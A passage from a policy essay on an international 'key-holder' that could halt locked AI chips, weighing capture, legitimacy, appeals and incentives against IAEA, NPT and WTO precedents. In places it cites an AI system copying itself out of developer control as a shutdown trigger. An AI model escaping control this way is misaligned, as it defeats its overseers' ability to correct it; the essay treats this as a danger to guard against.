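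Expiry dates limit how long a successful capture lasts. A weekly signature limits how long each decision to keep running remains in force, and fixed terms limit how long the decision-makers serve. The key-holder's whole mandate could also expire, perhaps after five years, unless its members renewed it. But each expiry gives captors another chance to bargain. Amano had promised not to seek a third term, and the United States wanted formal term limits, but he asked to delay them because he feared that developing countries would link the issue to who got the deputies' posts. A mandate that expires also needs a rule for what the chips do afterwards. If they stop, a state can threaten to block the renewal, and if they run without signatures, a company that dislikes the lock can wait for the mandate to expire.

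Rules fixed in advance would leave a captor much less discretion to exploit. Members could agree, for instance, that the bodies must not sign after an AI system has copied itself out of a developer's control, and must sign if no inspector has reported any of the listed dangers. A captured director would then have to break a published rule to misuse the key. But somebody would still have to decide whether the AI had copied itself, so captors would try to influence the evidence. They would also lobby over the wording of the rules before they took effect.

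Fixed rules therefore make the inspectors more important. The UN panel that reviewed inspections in Iraq in 1999 recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and restricting monitoring to its stated purpose. An AI key-holder should do the same, and have several teams check the equipment for hidden antennas. Permanent employees would still be citizens of some country, and governments would still look for vacancies to fill with their own candidates.

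## What would make the power legitimate, and who would join

Even a key-holder that nobody had captured could stop a country's chips by mistake, and the country would ask what gave the key-holder the right to decide. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a standard for judging bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. They use "legitimacy" to mean a right to rule.

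### A standard for international bodies

On this account, a legitimate institution gives governments and people a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. Legitimacy is a less demanding standard than justice. Governments disagree about what justice requires, so if only a fully just institution deserved support, no institution would get enough support.

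Buchanan and Keohane do not think state consent is enough. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state that would suffer badly outside the WTO hardly joins it freely. A country that could buy advanced AI chips only with a lock on them would be in much the same position. Buchanan and Keohane also do not require worldwide democracy, since there is no global public that could run one.

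The table lists what they require instead and applies it to the IAEA and to a key-holder.

| Requirement | IAEA | Key-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights | Strong: most democracies belong, and any of them can leave | Doubtful if a state that leaves still owns chips that need signatures |
| No persistent violation of basic human rights | Met: inspections rarely endanger anyone | At risk if a shutdown stops AI that hospitals or emergency services rely on |
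| Benefits that no better arrangement could provide | Considerable: no other body inspects nuclear sites in so many countries | Depends on how many chips have the lock, and on whether a milder measure would work |
| Integrity: it follows its own rules and pursues its stated goals | Mixed: the Board reported Romania but not South Korea | Untested, though identical signatures would prevent favouritism |
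| Reliable information for those who hold it to account | Fairly good for governments, which receive confidential reports | Difficult: the evidence may be secret, or dangerous to publish |
| Openness to outsiders who want to change its goals and rules | Partial: outside experts often depend on leaks | Possible if it publishes its reasons for every refusal |

An institution that falls short on rights, benefits or integrity can still have some claim to support, but the claim gets stronger with each requirement it meets. Information matters because outsiders can rarely check the other requirements themselves, but they can see whether the institution answers questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that doesn't answer questions with a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

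Continuing consent would be the hardest requirement for a key-holder to meet. A state can leave the IAEA by writing a letter, and its reactors keep running. If a state's chips stopped when it left a key-holder, its membership would hardly be voluntary. If the chips kept running, a state that planned to cheat could leave first.

Buchanan and Keohane also had weaker bodies in mind. They reject the stricter standards that philosophers apply to states, partly because global institutions "generally do not wield coercive power". A key-holder would have such power, so it might meet every requirement in the table and still not be legitimate.

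### Decisions that take effect before anyone can review them

A state can dispute an IAEA finding for months or years before it suffers any penalty, whereas a refused signature stops its chips within a week. The Security Council's blacklists of suspected terrorists, which Buchanan and Keohane mention as a global rule that can harm individuals, also penalize people before they can dispute the accusation. In October 2001 a Council committee blacklisted Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. The EU's highest court annulled the European freeze in 2008 for this reason. The Council later appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases, and it took Kadi off the list in 2012.

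The court accepted that an asset freeze has to come as a surprise, because a warning would let people move their money, but it wanted reasons and a hearing to follow soon afterwards. A company that expected a shutdown could likewise rush to finish a training run or copy its model elsewhere. Weekly signatures give some notice anyway, because operators would see that a signature was missing before their chips stopped.

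The evidence a key-holder needs should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that stopping the chips for a week without good reason does 10 units of harm, and that letting them run in a real emergency does 990. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of an emergency is above 1%, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.01 × 990 = 0.99 × 10). Committing to a year's pause would do 520 units of harm if unnecessary, so the chance of an emergency would have to be above 34%. A key-holder could get around this higher bar by stopping the chips one week at a time, always on a 1% suspicion. The rules should therefore require better evidence the longer a pause lasts.

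An appeal against a refusal to sign would have to go to people who took no part in it, and they would have days to decide. National courts could not hear the appeal if the key-holder had immunity, which protects it from hostile legislatures but also from people it has wronged. Under a 3-of-3 rule, winning an appeal would achieve nothing if the key-holder still declined to sign. The appeal panel would therefore need its own emergency key, which someone could also capture or steal.

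Compensation for a mistaken shutdown would be very expensive. If each of the world's 20 million leading AI chips rented for $2 an hour, a week's rent would be about $6.7 billion, or more than 37 times what the IAEA spent on verification in 2010. A key-holder could promise such sums only if governments guaranteed them. Those governments would then have a financial reason to oppose any shutdown, and an even stronger one to deny afterwards that a shutdown had been a mistake.

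The duty to restart may matter most, because a mistake that lasts a week does much less harm than one that lasts a year. Sanctions on Iraq lasted for years partly because nobody had specified how the case should end. With each refusal, a key-holder could publish the facts that would make it sign again. It should not be allowed to add demands later, as the Board did with Iran, unless it finds a new danger.

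### Mistakes of both kinds

Real emergencies would presumably be rare, so even a low false-alarm rate could make most shutdowns mistakes. Suppose one week in a thousand is dangerous, and the key-holder recognises 90% of the dangerous weeks but wrongly raises the alarm in 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 weeks, it would miss ten emergencies, stop the chips correctly 90 times and stop them wrongly 999 times, so about eleven shutdowns in twelve would be mistakes.

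Someone who expects a missed emergency to kill everyone may think this trade-off is worthwhile. But governments that had been through several false alarms might leave the scheme or break their locks, and the key-holder could then do nothing in a real emergency. Requiring a higher standard of proof would reduce false alarms, but the key-holder would miss more real dangers. Only better evidence, such as reports from inspectors already in the building, would reduce both kinds of mistake.

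Acting first can still be right. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate despite a serious shortcoming if there is no workable alternative, the situation without the institution would be "sufficiently grim", and it has the means and the will to correct the shortcoming. The first two conditions could well hold if an AI were copying itself from one data centre to another. To meet the third, the key-holder would have to explain itself within days and submit to a review.

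The lock could let any one of three bodies stop the chips for a week but require two to keep them stopped. The chips would normally need signatures from all three bodies, but after a week's pause they would need only two. This would limit the damage one mistaken or captured body could do. However, anyone who controlled the other two could restart the chips after a week, no matter how dangerous that was.

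### The bargain behind the NPT

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that many states will accept inspection. States that forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards keep the right to civilian nuclear technology in return, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states have joined, though North Korea later left. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has not confirmed this.

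The five nuclear powers do not have to accept safeguards, though all have volunteered some civilian sites of their own choosing. The United States made its offer in 1967, when countries such as West Germany and Japan were worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. An AI agreement could not repeat this exemption, because a treaty that left out the United States and China, which have the data centres that matter most, would control very little.

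Weak enforcement probably helped attract some members. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, industrial countries insisted on limiting routine inspections to agreed "strategic points". The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets a state leave at three months' notice, and it was originally set to last only 25 years, before its members made it permanent in 1995. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt are among the countries that have declined to adopt it. Such states might well have stayed out of a stricter treaty.

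But membership also grew when enforcement became harsher. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) puts the number of members at over 130. By then American pressure had ended plans for reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan, and the Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm. Dozens of states joined anyway. Some were new countries from the former Soviet Union, and many had no nuclear industry to inspect, so they had little to fear.

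Weak enforcement may also have made members more willing to keep their promises. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that the threat of penalties can weaken people's own reasons for honouring a deal. That is thin support for a claim about nuclear weapons. A simpler explanation for the treaty's popularity is that most members did not want a bomb, so they gave up little by joining.

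### Managing violations or punishing them

Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers, think that governments rarely break treaties on purpose, and that the usual causes of violations are vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time it takes to change an economy. For example, four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the harmful chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help. Sanctions would not have solved this problem, and they are also costly and hard to organise.

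Chayes and Chayes would rather clarify the rules, help states that are struggling, and keep asking for explanations until a deliberate violator has no excuses left. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a treaty with the United States allowed such radars only at the edge of the country. The United States complained for years but never withdrew from the treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

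Many violations of an AI treaty would be innocent. A company might misjudge the size of a training run, or a poor country might lose track of some chips. The only response Buterin's lock allows is to stop every chip in the world, which would be absurd in these cases.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) object that high compliance may only mean that treaties require little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses much less, switches to easier music, and makes no more mistakes than before. Cold War arms treaties often allowed what both sides were planning anyway. SALT II, for instance, let the number of long-range missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40%.

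They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and therefore need stronger penalties. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts the tariffs by 5% will hold if a cheat faces retaliation for two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

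A long halt to AI training would be a very deep commitment for the United States and China. The NPT is a shallow commitment for most of its members and a deep one only for the few that wanted a bomb. Its worst failures have been among those few, including Iraq and North Korea, so the good behaviour of the rest is weak evidence of how the leading AI powers would behave.

Oil tankers, which used to discharge oily water at sea, illustrate both pairs of ideas. From 1954 a treaty limited the amount, but nobody could easily measure it, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. Chayes and Chayes report that nearly all owners complied. Downs and colleagues reply that the rule worked because ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about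 $20,000 a day.

Requiring a chip lock would be the same kind of rule, since the lock is built into the equipment and makes violations difficult. The tanker case suggests it could work much better than a limit that countries merely promise to respect. But someone would have to check that chips had the lock and penalise anyone who sold or used chips without it. The key-holder could not do either by withholding its signature, because chips without the lock wouldn't need one.

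Chayes and Chayes give the better advice for everyday breaches of an AI treaty. But patient discussion would be too slow to stop a deliberate attempt to build a forbidden model, because the Krasnoyarsk dispute took years and a training run can take days. Downs and colleagues suspect that punishment works best when states carry it out themselves, however, and they do not make a case for a central enforcer.

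### Inspection as a threat

A state that means to keep an agreement may still refuse inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack. If any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal that much, no agreement is possible.

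Iraq in the 1990s was in this position, because the services that hid its weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspectors had to question those services and see his palaces to be sure Iraq had no forbidden weapons. Iraq obstructed these inspections more than any others, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had something to hide.

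Britain had a less dramatic reason to oppose inspections in the early 1930s. They would have shown how few military supplies it had, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise of protection. Governments did limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the shipyards. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory could quickly switch from civilian to military models. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the wider dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

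Satellites can find large AI data centres, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are being used to design medicines or weapons. An inspector inside might learn about military projects, trade secrets and the best places to attack.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows how countries can verify an agreement without exposing all their military secrets. The United States had wanted inspections anywhere at any time, until it realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The two sides settled for more limited monitoring, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. A chip could serve the same purpose for AI if it could prove that its owner had kept within a training limit and disclose nothing else. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring gave away nothing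 of military value, an agreement would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat.

Their model does not include an inspector who can also switch off what he inspects. A key-holder would therefore have to reassure states about more than the safety of their secrets, because a country would be in danger if its military came to depend on chips that foreigners could switch off during a war.

### The WTO and its missing judges

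The WTO is a test of whether a powerful country will keep accepting binding judgments. Before 1995, under an earlier trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Countries could appeal to a standing court of seven, called the Appellate Body. The WTO does not impose penalties itself but permits the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, which puts it somewhere between a reporting body and a key-holder.

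The United States had pushed for this system and won many cases under it. But it also lost some, especially over duties on cheap imports, and came to believe that the judges were inventing obligations. It could not veto their rulings, but new appointments needed every member's agreement, and from 2017 it blocked them all. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case, so any country that lost a dispute could stall the ruling by appealing it.

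A rule against vetoing decisions is therefore of limited use if a country can block the appointment of the people who make them. Blocking appointments at a key-holder would have a different effect, because an empty post would mean a missing signature, and everyone's chips would stop, including the obstructing country's. A country with many chips would hesitate to do that. But governments would surely want a fallback to keep the chips running when a post was vacant. The United States or China could then disable the lock in the same way, by leaving the posts empty.

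### When joining is worth the risk

Suppose a state values the restraint of others at 40 a year, after subtracting what it loses by restraining itself, and would lose 600 from a wrongful shutdown. It gains by joining if the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown is less than 1 in 15.

| Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Expected loss | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 28 |
| 5% | 30 | 10 |
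| 6.7% | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | −20 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how accurate a weekly decision would have to be. If the key-holder wrongly refused in one safe week out of a thousand, a state would have about a 5% chance each year of at least one wrongful refusal. At one week in 500, the chance would be about 10%. At one in a hundred, it would be about 40%, and no state with these values would join. In Coe and Vaynman's model, false accusations also make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state may suffer even if it complies.

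Reducing the loss from a mistaken shutdown helps as much as making one less likely. If keeping essential services running during a shutdown cut the loss from 600 to 300, the state would gain 10 by joining even with a 10% chance of a mistaken shutdown.

Direct power could also attract members. A government may be willing to stop a dangerous project but afraid to be the only one that does. Under a reporting body, it has to trust that other governments will act against a cheater. If they did so only one time in four, the restraint of others would be worth 10 instead of 40. The government would then prefer a key-holder if the chance of a wrongful shutdown was below 5%. With identical signatures, its own chips could not stop unless its rivals' locked chips stopped too.

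The WTO gives this argument some support. In the years before it opened, the United States had been threatening trade sanctions unilaterally, and Downs and colleagues cite the view that these threats inspired the WTO's stronger procedures. Other countries accepted tougher rulings partly because the rulings would bind the United States too. But they also wanted access to one another's markets, so it is hard to say how much binding the United States mattered to them.

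The assurance depends on how well the lock works. If a state thought its rivals had enough hidden chips to halve the value of their restraint, joining would be worth 20 before accounting for the risk of a mistake. With a 5% chance of a mistake, joining would leave the state 10 worse off.

### Who would sign

The United States would be the hardest to persuade. American companies have the most to lose from a shutdown, and their government can already restrict other countries' access to chips and models on its own, so a key-holder would mostly add limits on the United States itself. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. American leaders might still want one if they came to fear an uncontrolled AI, or a Chinese lead, more than losing their own freedom to continue developing AI.

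China has more to gain from American restraint, since it has fewer advanced chips and would lose less in a universal shutdown. But its reaction to a suspected switch in Nvidia's chips suggests it would want to inspect the locks and perhaps make them itself. It could also expect to be outvoted in an international body, as the Soviet Union expected in 1946. China might insist on holding one of the keys, and the United States would then demand another. Either country could then stop the world's chips, because they would need both keys to keep running.

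Middle powers such as Canada, Britain and the Netherlands start from a different position because another government can already cut them off, as the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed them. A key-holder on whose board they had votes could be an improvement, but only if the treaty also forbade the United States to issue such orders. Otherwise, both the key-holder and the United States could cut them off. A few of these countries have something to bargain with. For example, nobody can make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines.

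Countries with few chips have little to lose directly. They would probably join to get help with a technology they cannot afford to develop, as many did when they joined the IAEA, and they would resent a treaty that froze the lead of those already ahead. Their membership would make the key-holder more representative but would do little to control AI, and larger states would be tempted to buy their votes.

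These differences suggest that a key-holder could gather a hundred members and still lack the two that matter, the United States and China. Its founding treaty could take effect only once both have ratified it, so that neither has to stop alone. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a similar clause, which requires 44 named states to ratify it. The United States and China signed that treaty but never ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.
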